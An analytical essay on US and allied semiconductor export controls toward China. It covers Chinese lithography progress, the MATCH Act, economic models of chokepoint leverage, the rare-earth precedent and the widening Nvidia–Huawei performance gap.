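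It is still unclear how well China's DUV lithography machines work. JP Morgan's analysts told clients that high-volume production depends on accuracy and reliability over thousands of wafers, and a handful of machines doesn't demonstrate either. Quadruple patterning is especially demanding, so a machine good enough for 28 nm may fail at 7 nm. DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported at the end of July that Aishengna had delivered its first five machines, but fabs still had to test them. The machines may never enter production. SMEE announced a 28 nm immersion machine in 2023, and no fab has ever put it to use.

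Tom's Hardware attributes the limit of five machines in 2026 to delays at the Japanese companies that supply many critical parts. Aishengna therefore needs continued Japanese exports or new domestic suppliers to reach 20 machines in 2027. If Japan restricted the parts, they would become a chokepoint for China's replacement for a foreign machine.

China has done better with other tools. Domestic companies won 35% of Chinese fabs' equipment purchases in 2025, up from about 10% three years earlier. Their share varied by type:

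| Type of tool | Domestic share of purchases, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Etching and thin-film deposition | Above 40% |
| Measurement and inspection | 25% |
| Lithography | 18% |

Most of the domestic lithography machines went to older nodes or to packaging, so the 18% figure greatly overstates how independent China is at 7 nm. The 35% average is also a poor guide to independence, because a fab that can replace nine of its ten kinds of tool still stops if it loses the tenth. Both figures cover only purchases, and most of the machines already in the fabs are foreign.

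The shares should keep rising for political reasons. Since the end of 2025, fabs adding capacity have had to buy at least half their equipment from domestic companies. Naura, China's largest toolmaker, was already the world's fifth largest by sales in 2025. But in March 2026, SMIC's co-founder and the heads of three other companies, including Naura, described the country's tool industry as "small, fragmented, and weak" and called for mergers.

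### The EUV prototype

Chinese engineers completed a prototype EUV machine in a secure laboratory in Shenzhen in early 2025, according to a Reuters investigation that Tom's Hardware summarises. When Reuters reported on it that December, the machine had produced EUV light but had not printed anything on a wafer. More than 3,000 researchers work on the programme, which Huawei coordinates. The government wants chips from the machine by 2028, but people close to the project told Reuters that 2030 was more realistic.

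The EUV light source is one of the main obstacles. A group in Harbin has reached around 100 watts, compared with about 600 watts in ASML's production machines. A team under Lin Nan, who worked at ASML from 2015 to 2021, converts 3.42% of its laser's energy into EUV light, but a commercial machine needs about 5.5%. In October 2026 a start-up called Langdao Silex unveiled a 15-watt source. The company claims that 90% of the parts are Chinese, and Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, estimates that the source is three to five years from mass production.

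Even with a finished light source, China would still have to build the mirrors and the moving stages. Experts interviewed for *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubted that China could build a commercially viable machine within ten years. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in South Korea, suspected that some announcements were meant to persuade the United States that its controls were pointless. Kim Hyung-joon of Seoul National University pointed to a more ordinary motive, that state-funded projects have to show results to keep their funding.

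ASML took 13 years to get from its first prototypes to EUV-made chips in phones. At twice that pace, China would reach that point in about 2031 or 2032. A few working chips by 2030 seem possible, but volume production by then would require more than twice ASML's pace. Doubts that China will succeed within ten years may be too pessimistic, since it knows which design works and doesn't need the machine to be profitable, but they are hard to dismiss while nobody has reported a printed wafer.

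### The MATCH Act

In April 2026 members of both houses of the US Congress introduced the MATCH Act, which targets sales of new chipmaking machines to China and servicing of those it already owns. The original version would have banned both sales and servicing of immersion DUV machines for SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong and two memory makers. It gave the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to adopt matching rules, after which the United States could act alone.

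*Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported that in July lawmakers put the act and two other chip measures into the annual defence bill. Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed the measures on 3 December. By then negotiators had softened the servicing rule. According to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China instead of facing an outright ban.

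The MATCH Act had not become law by 8 December. Faisal described Scott as the last lawmaker whose approval the measures needed, but Senator Ruben Gallego has since said that the act is too broad and may be dropped from the defence bill. If that happens, Congress might not consider it until 2027, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026).

Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch government's opposition to the MATCH Act at a meeting of trade ministers on 30 November, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), a Chinese state agency's summary of reporting by Politico. The Dutch government argues that it alone should decide what Dutch companies export. The Netherlands also has a lot of money at stake, because China provides about a fifth of sales at ASML, a Dutch company, and JP Morgan estimated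 that the act could cut ASML's 2028 revenue by 10%, according to 葉 (2026), in *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝*.

Strict limits on servicing could hurt SMIC faster than a ban on new machines, because China prints all its advanced chips on ASML machines. Chinese fabs have been preparing for such limits by hiring independent engineers and buying parts on the grey market. These steps might keep older machines running, but they are less likely to maintain the accuracy that quadruple patterning needs.

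### Did the controls delay China or spur it on?

Huawei's phone processors suggest that export controls have delayed China. In 2020, TSMC made Huawei's best phone processor on its 5 nm process. Five years later, Huawei's Kirin 9030 was made on a process equivalent to TSMC's 6 nm process, N6, which is less advanced than the one Huawei used before the controls.

SMIC's record gives a rough estimate of the delay. The company reached 65, 28 and 14 nm four or five years after the first chipmaker did, so at that pace it would have made 5 nm chips in 2024 or 2025. It hasn't yet, and if N+4 arrives in late 2027 at the earliest, the delay will be at least two or three years. SMIC's progress at 7 nm is consistent with this, because 7 nm was the last node a fab could make without EUV at a tolerable cost.

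This estimate assumes that SMIC would have kept up its old pace. GlobalFoundries and UMC gave up on 7 nm even though they could buy any machine they wanted. SMIC might have done the same without Huawei's orders, which it got because of the controls. In that case, China's chip production could have been less advanced today without the controls.

The evidence that controls spurred China is strongest for toolmakers. Before the controls, Chinese fabs could rely on American tools and had little reason to accept worse domestic ones. The domestic share of China's equipment purchases more than tripled in the three years after the October 2022 rules. Revenue at Naura, a Chinese toolmaker, rose from 6 billion yuan in 2020 to 27 billion in the first nine months of 2025. Huawei has also brought out several processors without access to the leading Western design software, which suggests that Chinese alternatives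 now work.

ASML opposes the MATCH Act on the grounds that a blockade would speed up Chinese toolmaking, according to 快科技's *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026). The company would lose sales under the act, so its opinion alone is weak evidence, but the purchase figures also support its claim.

China's gains in chipmaking tools don't prove that export controls caused them. China was funding chipmakers and toolmakers long before 2020, and Naura would have grown anyway in a country that spent a record $49.5 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024. Domestic companies also have their smallest share in lithography, which foreign governments have restricted most tightly. They should have done better there if the restrictions were the main reason Chinese chipmakers switched to domestic tools. But lithography tools are also the hardest to build, so this comparison can't rule that explanation out.

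Export controls probably both slow China's progress and hasten its self-sufficiency, because the two effects apply to different stages of the technology's spread. Controls can delay SMIC's next node by several years and also bring forward the date when China no longer needs ASML.

The size of each effect depends on what China would have done without the controls, and there is no close comparison. Russia and India had far smaller budgets, and other foundries had no government prepared to pay for production at almost any price. Washington also tightened its rules partly in response to Chinese progress, so a period of tight controls and fast progress doesn't show which caused which. SMIC would have reached the expensive step to EUV at about the same time even without the controls, so it is hard to tell how much of its slowdown at 5 nm comes from the controls and how much from the difficulty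 of a node that only three companies have mastered.

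## How quickly does leverage fall once another supplier exists?

A government that controls a chokepoint can keep a technology from a rival or threaten a cut-off to make others accept its conditions. A new supplier can weaken that threat long before it matches the old one. In a standard economic model, the controlling side loses about half its leverage as its competitors grow from 1% to 10% of the market. Leverage over chips will probably fall more slowly, because a small chipmaker can't increase its sales tenfold as soon as buyers need it to. The history of rare earths suggests that using a chokepoint leads others to look for ways around it, but that the chokepoint can still work 15 years later.

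### Leverage as a gap between two positions

*A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2024) models a powerful country, or hegemon, that can threaten to stop supplying foreign firms that refuse its demands. A firm complies if doing so would cost it less than losing the hegemon's inputs. The hegemon's power over the firm is therefore the gap between what the firm earns with those inputs and what it earns without them.

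Suppose that losing American AI chips would cost a country $10 billion a year. Its companies would accept chips with built-in usage limits only if the limits cost them less than that. Now suppose that a rival's chips reduce the loss to $4 billion. The limits then have to cost less than $4 billion, even if American companies still sell most of the country's chips.

A hegemon can increase its power by making its own products better or cheaper, or by keeping the alternatives poor. It can also combine threats. *A Framework for Geoeconomics* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) gives the example of a country that threatens to withhold both semiconductors and access to dollar payments. A rival chipmaker weakens only the semiconductor part of that threat.

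### What a small competitor does to the price

How much a cut-off hurts depends on how easily buyers can switch. Economists often describe this with a constant elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$. If one supplier raises its price by 1% relative to the others, its sales fall by about $\sigma$% relative to theirs. The cost of one useful unit of the input, bought from the best mix of suppliers, is then

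$$P = \left(\sum_k a_k\, p_k^{1-\sigma}\right)^{-\frac{1}{\sigma-1}}$$

where $p_k$ is the price that supplier $k$ charges and $a_k$ reflects how much buyers value its product. Each supplier's share of spending equals its share of the sum in brackets. Removing a supplier with share $s$ leaves a fraction $1-s$ of the sum, so the cost rises by a factor of

$$\frac{P'}{P} = (1-s)^{-\frac{1}{\sigma-1}}$$

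The table shows this factor for two values of $\sigma$. The last column adds suppliers in the target's own country.

| Share of foreign supply cut off | $\sigma = 5$ | $\sigma = 2$ | $\sigma = 5$, with 20% of spending at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 3.2 | 100 | 2.0 |
| 95% | 2.1 | 20 | 1.7 |
| 90% | 1.8 | 10 | 1.5 |
| 85% | 1.6 | 6.7 | 1.4 |
| 50% | 1.2 | 2.0 | 1.1 |

Clayton and colleagues use the same expression as the building block of their own measure of power. Their full formula for the price rise in a sector is

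$$R = \left[1-f+f\,(1-\omega)^{\frac{\eta-1}{\sigma-1}}\right]^{-\frac{1}{\eta-1}}$$

Here $f$ is the share of spending that goes to foreign suppliers, $\omega$ is the hegemon's share of that foreign spending, and $\eta$ measures how readily buyers switch between home and foreign products. With no home suppliers, $f = 1$ and the formula reduces to the simple one. The last column of the table uses $f = 0.8$ and, like the economists' work, sets $\eta$ to half of $\sigma$. The economists convert the price rise into power by taking its logarithm, multiplying by the sector's share of the target's spending, and scaling up the result to get the loss of profits.

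Home suppliers limit the damage. If the hegemon controls every foreign supplier, the price in the last column rises 2.9 times, whereas the simple formula puts no limit on the increase. The last column is therefore a better guide for a country like China, which has its own chip industry, than for one that imports all its chips.

In the simple case, the hegemon loses half of its power when the alternatives grow from 1% to 10% of the market, whatever the value of $\sigma$, because power depends on the logarithm of the price rise. Growth from 10% to 50% removes another 35% of the original power. With home suppliers, the two losses are 42% and 39%. Clayton and colleagues find a similar pattern in finance, where most of the loss of American power would come as an alternative system grew from 1% to 10%, and much less from its next 40 percentage points. The United States and its allies often control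 more than 80 or 90% of the financial services that other countries import.

The results depend heavily on $\sigma$. Clayton and colleagues use 6 for goods, which gives slightly lower factors than 5 does, and only 1.76 for financial services, which are hard to replace. They warn that such elasticities are notoriously difficult to estimate. Nobody seems to have a good figure for chipmaking tools, so the table is useful mainly for showing the shape of the decline.

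The same arithmetic applies when an ally drops out. ASML had 91% of the market for immersion DUV machines around 2021, so with $\sigma = 5$, a Dutch cut-off alone would have raised China's costs for these machines to about 1.8 times their previous level. If Japan had joined, China would also have lost access to Nikon, which had the other 9%, leaving no foreign supplier. A partner with 9% of the market can therefore determine whether the threat is moderate or severe. Such partnerships are hard to maintain. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) describes mistrust and violations within CoCom, the Western group that coordinated Cold War export controls, even though conditions strongly favoured cooperation.

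### Russia's move away from Western finance

Russia began to reduce its dependence on Western finance after it invaded Crimea in 2014 and expected more sanctions. It built its own system for messages between banks and bought more financial services from Asia. Clayton and colleagues estimate that the share of Russia's imported financial services supplied by the United States and its allies was steady at 94% before 2014 and fell to 84% by 2021. China's share rose from about 0.6% to 6.2%, and Singapore's from 1.0% to 2.3%.

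They estimate that these changes roughly halved the allies' financial power over Russia. The fall in the allies' share accounts for about 40% of that drop by their formula, so the rest presumably came from Russia spending less on foreign finance overall. They believe the loss of power partly explains why the 2022 sanctions had a muted effect.

This estimate comes from the model, so it can't independently test the model. The trade data are also noisy. For example, Russia's purchases from Cyprus rose sharply, and the economists count Cyprus as an American ally, although the EU worried that Russians controlled some of its financial institutions. Still, a country preparing for a cut-off substantially weakened its effect in only seven years, while its main suppliers kept more than four-fifths of the market throughout.

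### Why chips may not follow the formula

The formula assumes that the remaining suppliers can sell as much as anyone wants at the old price. A bank that loses access to one payment system can move its business to another fairly quickly, but a chip buyer may have nowhere to go if the remaining suppliers can't expand. If a rival has 10% of the market and buyers keep spending the same amount, the rival has to sell ten times as much after the cut-off. The table below uses $\sigma = 5$ to compare how much useful supply buyers still have in that case and when the rival can't expand at all.

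| Rival's share before the cut-off | Supply left if the rival expands freely | Supply left if it can't expand |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 32% | 0.3% |
| 10% | 56% | 6% |
| 50% | 84% | 42% |

Whether a rival can expand matters a great deal when its market share is small. A rival with 10% of the market is a serious alternative if it can expand, but a very poor one otherwise. Even if it doubled its output every year, it would need more than three years to grow tenfold. China's immersion DUV programme plans to more than double its output every year, but it is starting from only five machines. For chips, leverage therefore depends less on the rival's current share than on how fast it can build fabs and get the tools for them.

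Clayton and colleagues say their estimates describe the medium run, after firms have had time to rearrange their purchases, and assume the target is too small to affect world prices. But China is so large that if it suddenly had to buy all of its chips or tools from a few remaining suppliers, those suppliers' prices would jump.

The formula allows for buyers who prefer the hegemon's product, but it treats a larger number of worse chips as a reasonable replacement for good ones. This works for some uses. A buyer training a large AI model, however, also has to pay for the extra electricity and connect the additional chips without slowing them down. That makes replacement harder than it would be at $\sigma = 5$, so the column for $\sigma = 2$ may be more realistic.

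The results also depend on what counts as one input. If all lithography machines were one product, Chinese toolmakers' 18% share of the country's purchases would imply that losing the foreign machines raises costs to only about 1.5 times their earlier level, with $\sigma = 5$. That estimate is far too low for the machines that make advanced chips. Clayton and colleagues acknowledge that broad categories can hide control over narrow inputs, and cite rare earths as a likely example.

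Chokepoints give less leverage over military buyers than over commercial ones. A price increase that would ruin a phone company may hardly matter to an army that needs a few thousand chips for missiles. The army can pay for chips from a production line with a very low yield, or use older chips. Dallas (2024) argues that American chokepoints in design software and equipment work only if the finished product is necessary for China's strategic aims and the supply chain runs in a straight line towards it. These conditions do not always hold, so a high market share can make policymakers overconfident.

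The United States has also used up some of its leverage by carrying out part of its threat. A company that can't buy the best chips has nothing more to lose from a ban on them. The government that imposed the ban can still offer to lift it, or threaten to cut off something it still allows, such as servicing for older machines. But market shares under a ban are a poor guide to how much leverage remains. Chinese buyers may choose a domestic chip because it is good enough, or because they can't get the one they want.

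### Does using a chokepoint wear it out?

*Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) explains why chokepoints can last. Global networks tend to develop hubs because new members want to connect to places others already use. A state with authority over a hub can watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") or shut others out (the "chokepoint effect").

A state with a hub on its territory can use it as leverage only if it also has laws and agencies that can force companies to act. Farrell and Newman argue that the United States and its allies could both monitor banks and exclude them from the main financial messaging network. On the internet, the United States could collect information but lacked the domestic institutions to demand that other countries be cut off. In chipmaking, the United States, the Netherlands and Japan all have working export control systems, so the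 harder problem is getting them to agree.

Farrell and Newman expect the imbalances between states to endure. They contrast this with an older view, associated with Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, that lopsided networks even out as others fill the gaps. Chipmaking lies somewhere between these views. A bank gains directly when other banks join its payment network, but a phone maker gains little when a competitor orders from the same foundry. TSMC and ASML owe their positions mostly to scale and experience, which a government can try to buy for a domestic company.

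How long a chokepoint lasts in a physical supply chain depends heavily on the relationships between companies. If a toolmaker's engineers adjust its machines inside the customer's fab, a rival has to replace their knowledge as well as the hardware. A supplier of standard parts is easier to replace. The number of dominant companies on each side of the market also matters, because a dominant buyer can create a new supplier by placing orders.

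Controls change the interests of all these companies. Chinese fabs gain a reason to buy domestic tools and to help improve them by testing them and reporting faults. Foreign toolmakers have an interest in lobbying against the controls or finding ways to keep selling. A control can therefore weaken the commercial relationships that made the chokepoint durable.

Clayton and colleagues take this reasoning to an extreme in a model of payment systems. They assume that the hegemon demands everything it can, which leaves other countries no better off than if they had refused. Using the hegemon's system also takes business away from a country's home system, which needs users to improve, so the country's best policy is to subsidise the home system and ban the foreign one. As each country leaves, the hegemon's system becomes less useful to the others, which gives them more reason to leave too. The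 economists call this a fragmentation doom loop.

Real hegemons don't extract everything, so complete separation is unlikely. But China's requirement that new fab capacity use at least half domestic equipment looks like a partial version of the same policy. The model also implies that a hegemon can gain by credibly promising to use its power rarely, because other countries then have less reason to pay for worse alternatives.

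Yoon and colleagues (2026) use game theory to study how strict export controls should be. In Ansari's summary of their model, very strict controls speed up the target's own innovation, while very lenient ones let it get around the rules, so the best policy lies between the two. *The Silicon Sword Hanging Over China's Head* also uses game theory but puts more weight on America's current strength. In its model, the United States moves first and China has to choose among costly responses. The two approaches are compatible, because a control can hurt its target badly this year and still give it a good reason to build a replacement. Neither settles how strict today's controls should be, which depends on how fast China's engineers can respond.

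Two findings support the claim in the Stimson Center's *The "Chokepoint" Fallacy of Tech Export Controls* (2024) that controls encourage domestic development. *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) reports the results of a search of company documents, using language models, for signs of economic pressure. Chinese firms responded to the American chip controls by doing more research and development at home, while Western firms mostly said that they complied. *Hard Then, Harder Now* describes Huawei as having come back arguably stronger, through its own innovation and a wider range of products. Neither finding shows by how many years the controls have shortened foreign leverage.

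Foreign customers can also respond by designing American parts out of their products. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites two studies from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. According to one, such redesign and evasion could make controls less effective in the long term. The other, a study of thirty firms, found no harm to innovation from the controls. Controls could therefore become less effective without doing much damage to the companies that lose sales.

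### What happened after China restricted rare earths

In an older case, China controlled the supply of rare earths, a group of 17 metals that manufacturers use in small quantities for magnets, catalysts, lamps and many other products. China mined 98% of the world's total in 2009. In July 2010 it cut its export quota for the second half of the year by 72%, and in September it stopped shipments to Japan during a dispute over a fishing boat. Prices outside China rose between 10 and 45 times, depending on the metal, and stayed high for about five years. China lifted the quotas in 2015 after losing a case at the World Trade Organization.

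In *Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains* (2025), Alfaro, Fadinger and colleagues studied how the industries that use these metals responded. They measured each industry's exposure by how much of each metal it needed and how hard that metal was to replace. They then used a language model to search patents from 2002 to 2018 for inventions that used rare earths more efficiently or avoided them.

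After the restrictions, an industry outside China whose exposure was one standard deviation higher had 7.4% more of these patents. There was no clear increase inside China, where the metals remained plentiful. The more exposed foreign industries also increased their exports faster, by 0.35 percentage points a year for each standard deviation of exposure. The restrictions apparently pushed foreign manufacturers into improvements that helped them compete.

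To estimate the wider effect, Alfaro and colleagues simulated a Chinese export tax with and without this innovation. When companies could innovate, the tax reduced GDP in other regions by 0.013% to 0.029%. When technology stayed fixed, the losses were around three times as large, though still small. These figures depend on a model calibrated to reproduce the increase in patents. The patent results are stronger evidence because they compare more and less exposed industries before and after 2010.

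New mines reduced China's leverage much less. An Australian company's plant in Malaysia began producing in 2013. The main American mine reopened but soon closed when its owner went bankrupt, then restarted under new owners in 2018. China's share of mining has fallen to about 60%, but China still does around 90% of the processing. By the simple formula with $\sigma = 5$, a fall in share from 98% to 60% would lower the price increase from 2.7 times to 1.3 times. China kept much more leverage than the formula implies, because foreign mines often had nowhere else to send their ore for processing.

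China used the same chokepoint again in 2025. The Institute for Progress in Washington (IFP, 2025) described China's new controls as covering exports to every country and some products made abroad. After 15 years of warnings, China's threat still won a concession from the United States, which then agreed to suspend for a year a rule that extended its own export controls to foreign affiliates of restricted companies.

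One reason may be that the pressure to innovate didn't last. The increase in rare-earth patents disappeared after China lifted its quotas in 2015. Companies had found some ways to use less of the rare earths, but cheap Chinese supplies removed much of the reason to build a complete alternative. A chokepoint may therefore last longer if the controlling state uses it briefly and then resumes sales. The American chip controls have lasted four years and mostly become stricter, so Chinese companies have strong reason to plan for a permanent cut-off.

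China can also try to use fewer advanced chips, just as foreign manufacturers learned to use less of the rare metals. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* cites a January 2025 Brookings article arguing that the controls may have sped up Chinese AI by forcing engineers to make better use of limited computing power. More efficient software weakens the chokepoint even if Chinese fabs don't improve. But foreign AI companies can often copy these methods, so efficiency may reduce China's dependence on imported chips more than it closes the gap with competitors.

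### How much time denial buys

Supporters of the controls can accept much of this and still favour them. Camba (2026), in *The Burn and the Choke*, argues that American leverage over chips will outlast Chinese leverage over rare earths. Other countries have large deposits and already know how to refine the metals, so high prices bring new projects. China can't get advanced lithography tools by paying more. Camba adds that a rare-earth ban raises prices for China's own manufacturers, while the United States can set precise performance limits and keep selling weaker chips to China.

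Those sales are a way of preserving leverage. Camba points out that the chips America permits are better than the Chinese alternatives, so Chinese companies stay dependent on American hardware and software. Late in 2025 the United States allowed sales of Nvidia's H200, an older AI chip, to selected Chinese customers for a fee. Beijing signalled that it would restrict purchases. This fits Clayton and colleagues' model well. The supplier tries to keep the alternatives weak, and the target limits its own use of a better product to protect them.

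Smuggling gives China another, limited source of chips. Camba cites an estimate that smugglers brought in about 140,000 advanced AI chips in 2024, equal to 6–10% of China's AI computing capacity. A domestic chipmaker with the same share would take away a lot of leverage if it could expand. Smugglers are a much weaker threat because they depend on the same American suppliers and would struggle to deliver ten times as much.

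Camba is probably right that chips are harder to replace than rare earths, but he is too quick to call rare earths a single-use weapon, since China has used them successfully twice. One of his strongest points is that each use of a chokepoint weakens it, as when American companies responded by investing in mines, but he doesn't give equal weight to China's spending on chipmaking tools, which is the same kind of reaction. His case for chips also relies partly on American companies continuing to bring out better generations, an advantage that needs separate examination.

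Whether denial is worthwhile depends on timing. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) says the outcome depends on how soon AI becomes transformative and what China's chip industry can make by then. Suppose, purely for illustration, that China would need 15 years to replace its foreign suppliers if it could keep buying from them, but only ten if they cut it off today. A cut-off would then deny China their products for up to ten years, but the controlling states would lose the last five years of leverage. That is worthwhile if the most important decisions about AI come in the next few years, but not if they come after year ten, when those states would most need the leverage they had given up.

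The tradeoff is worse for a government that wants to build safety rules into chips. Denying a country chips can slow its AI projects, but the rules in a chip affect only the people who use it. A country that has lost access to American chips has no reason to accept their limits unless the United States offers to sell to it again before the country's own chips are good enough.

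## Does progress at the frontier restore the leverage?

Progress at the frontier preserves a controlling state's leverage only over buyers who need to keep up with rivals, such as a company competing to train the largest AI models. By the time Huawei matches one Nvidia chip, Nvidia is selling a better one, so the United States still has something these buyers need that China lacks. Buyers who need only a fixed amount of computing stop depending on American chips once another supplier can provide that amount, even if American chips keep improving.

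### Keeping up and having enough

Running a particular AI model or controlling a particular machine takes about as much computing next year as it does today. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002), a report by the US government's audit office, gives a military example. The F-22 fighter, then in preproduction testing, relied on an Intel processor with features of 0.8 microns (800 nm). Plants in China could already make chips at least four generations more advanced. The defence experts GAO consulted added that having the components didn't mean China could build the aircraft.

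Some uses fall in between. A country may need only a fixed number of chips to run one copy of a model, but if it uses AI to find software flaws before a rival does, the number of copies each side can run matters.

A simple example shows the difference. Suppose that the leader's best chip doubles in performance every $d$ years and that the follower is always $L$ years behind. If the leader's performance is 1 in year 0, then in year $t$ the two have

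$$P_{\text{leader}} = 2^{t/d}, \qquad P_{\text{follower}} = 2^{(t-L)/d}$$

The ratio of the leader's performance to the follower's is $2^{L/d}$, which doesn't change over time. But the follower also reaches every level of performance exactly $L$ years after the leader.

A realistic doubling time is 1.43 years, the figure given in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026). A realistic lag is four years, roughly what the research organisation Epoch AI estimates for Huawei's AI chips.

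| Year | Leader | Follower | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.14 | 7 |
| 4 | 7 | 1 | 7 |
| 8 | 48 | 7 | 7 |

In year 4 the follower has everything the leader had in year 0. Faster progress would have increased the ratio (from 7 to 16 if performance doubled every year), but it wouldn't have delayed the follower in reaching that level.

Real chips fit the example fairly well. On paper, Nvidia's B300 can do 6.75 times as many operations per second as Huawei's Ascend 950. The match is partly luck, because that figure is for very coarse 4-bit numbers. With 8-bit numbers, the ratio is about 4.5. Memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip fetches data, has improved much more slowly, doubling every 3.3 to 3.4 years. A four-year lag should therefore produce a bandwidth ratio of about 2.3, and the B300 actually has twice the bandwidth of the better version of the Ascend 950. Bandwidth often limits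 how fast a chip can produce text from a finished model, so Huawei is closer to Nvidia at that task than it is in operations per second.

The constant lag is an assumption, and the leader does better if the follower improves more slowly than it does. Suppose the follower starts seven times behind and doubles its performance only every two years. It would reach the leader's present level in 5.6 years, but it would reach the level the leader will have in ten years almost a decade after the leader does. In that case, progress at the frontier delays the follower, but mostly in reaching future thresholds.

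### From two generations to the largest possible lead

American officials once considered a lead of a few years over China sufficient. In March 2001 the Commerce Department's under secretary for export administration told GAO that the practice was to keep China at least two generations, or about three to four years, behind the most advanced commercial chipmaking. No regulation mentioned this practice, and the Departments of Commerce, Defense and State denied that it was policy. However, Commerce's written comments said that the department limited certain exports to technology two generations behind.

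GAO found that China's lag had shrunk from between seven and ten years in 1986 to two years or less. Its chart allows a rough check of when each country reached a given feature size. The United States reached 0.35 microns in 1994–95 and China in 1999, a lag of four or five years. At 0.18 microns, the lag was two or three years. American chipmakers shrank their smallest features from 1 micron to 0.13 over the same period, so a leader can advance quickly and still lose most of its lead.

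One reason was that the United States acted almost alone. It belonged to the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 33 countries that coordinate export controls, but no other member saw China's purchases of chipmaking equipment as a concern. When the Commerce Department refused in 1998 to let the American company Emcore sell a machine to a Chinese research institute, the German company Aixtron sold the institute an equivalent one. The United States also approved most sales itself, and between 1997 and 2000 it denied only 0.4% of licence applications for chipmaking equipment, measured by value.

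The Defense Department disputed GAO's estimate of how far China lagged. The estimate was also based on China's newest plants, all eight of which foreign firms had funded or partly owned. China then began catching up more slowly, and in a 2008 follow-up, GAO found that it was still one generation behind.

In September 2022 the White House rejected what Jake Sullivan called a "sliding scale" approach, under which the United States needed to stay only a couple of generations ahead. Sullivan said the country must now "maintain as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips (*Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, 2022).

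The chip rules that followed in October set a fixed limit. They covered chips with fast connections to other chips and a score of at least 4,800 on a measure called Total Processing Performance, which multiplies operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, was over the limit.

Under a sliding scale that always lets a buyer get four-year-old chips, the buyer stays about seven times behind, at the doubling time used above. Under a fixed ceiling, the buyer is about seven times behind after four years and almost 50 times behind after eight. These gaps hold only while the buyer has no other supplier. The Ascend 950 scores about 8,000 on the same measure, so the United States can't gain much by offering China a chip that just meets the 2022 limit.

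Governments therefore face pressure to raise an export limit once others can supply what it forbids. In January 2002 the US president raised the limit on computer exports to countries including China and Russia from 85,000 to 190,000 million operations per second. Another 2002 GAO report, also titled *Export Controls*, noted that the official justification focused on how widely available such computers were. Similarly, in December 2025 the United States approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chip. McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit* attributes the decision partly to concern that Huawei was becoming a viable competitor. Nvidia had surpassed the H200 in 2024, so the approval looks much like a return to the sliding scale.

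### What Nvidia's past progress shows

Del Sozzo and colleagues collected the specifications of 102 Nvidia data-centre chips released between 2007 and 2025. They fitted exponential curves to the specifications, first for all the chips and then for a smaller group made up of the best chips of each year.

| Measure | Doubling time, all chips (years) | Doubling time, best chips (years) |
|---|---|---|
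| Computing with 16-bit numbers | 1.43 | 1.32 |
| Memory size and bandwidth | 3.3–3.4 | 2.7 |
| Launch price | 5.0 | 3.4 |
| Power consumption | 15 | 8.5 |

The computing figures are theoretical maximums that real programs rarely reach. The smooth curve also hides some large jumps. Nvidia added support for 16-bit arithmetic in 2016 and special circuits for AI calculations in 2017, which together raised 16-bit performance roughly tenfold. Nvidia can't add those features again, so it needs new ideas to keep up the same pace.

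Del Sozzo and colleagues measured the effect of export controls by comparing the best chip available in the United States with the best one Nvidia could legally export. Under the rules of early 2025, the American chip was 23.6 times as powerful. The H200 decision cut this to 3.54 times, and the gap in performance per dollar fell from 5.2 to 2.6 times. These gaps are largest for calculations with 4-bit numbers, which only the newest chips support. With 8-bit numbers, the performance gap would be about 15 times before the decision and 2.3 times after it.

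The gap is smaller mostly in theory. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* reports that Nvidia considers itself "effectively foreclosed" from China's data-centre market. American regulators require Chinese customers to use H200s inside China, but Beijing has told technology companies to use Nvidia hardware only in their overseas operations.

Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt that controls can preserve such gaps for long. They point to Britain's restrictions on exporting textile machinery during the industrial revolution, which did not keep the technology from reaching the United States and continental Europe. They also cite China's progress in memory chips and the AI company DeepSeek, which reportedly trained a competitive model on a few thousand weakened Nvidia chips.

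This is good evidence that followers eventually get a technology, but weaker evidence that the leader's relative advantage disappears. The spread of British textile machines shows that rivals passed a fixed threshold, but not how far they were behind the best British mills. The chip data can't settle the question either, because they include no Chinese chips.

One of their comparisons does show a follower closing a relative gap. In 2017 Nvidia's best chip was 5.1 times as fast at 16-bit arithmetic as the best chip from AMD, its American competitor. By 2025 AMD's best chip was 12% faster than Nvidia's. AMD could buy advanced manufacturing from TSMC, which Huawei can't, so the comparison suggests that controls on chipmaking do more to preserve Nvidia's lead over Huawei than Nvidia's designs do. Nvidia still dominated the market in 2025, partly because programmers rely on its software.

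### Is the US–China computing gap widening?

Two analyses forecast that American chips will pull further ahead. McGuire, at the Council on Foreign Relations, wrote one in December 2025 to argue against selling the H200 to China. The other is from Epoch AI, with figures from 2026.

| Measure | McGuire | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's best chip compared with Huawei's, at the time of writing | 5 times | About 7 times |
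| The same comparison in 2027 | 17 times | 17.5 times |
| Huawei's output of computing in 2026, as a share of Nvidia's | 4% | Under 4% |
| Later share | 2% in 2027 | About 1% in 2028, using only Chinese memory |

McGuire assumes that Huawei makes far more chips than most analysts expect, so the output figures favor Huawei. But both analyses rely on the two companies' published plans, and either company could miss its targets, so the close agreement on the 2027 gap is less reassuring than it looks.

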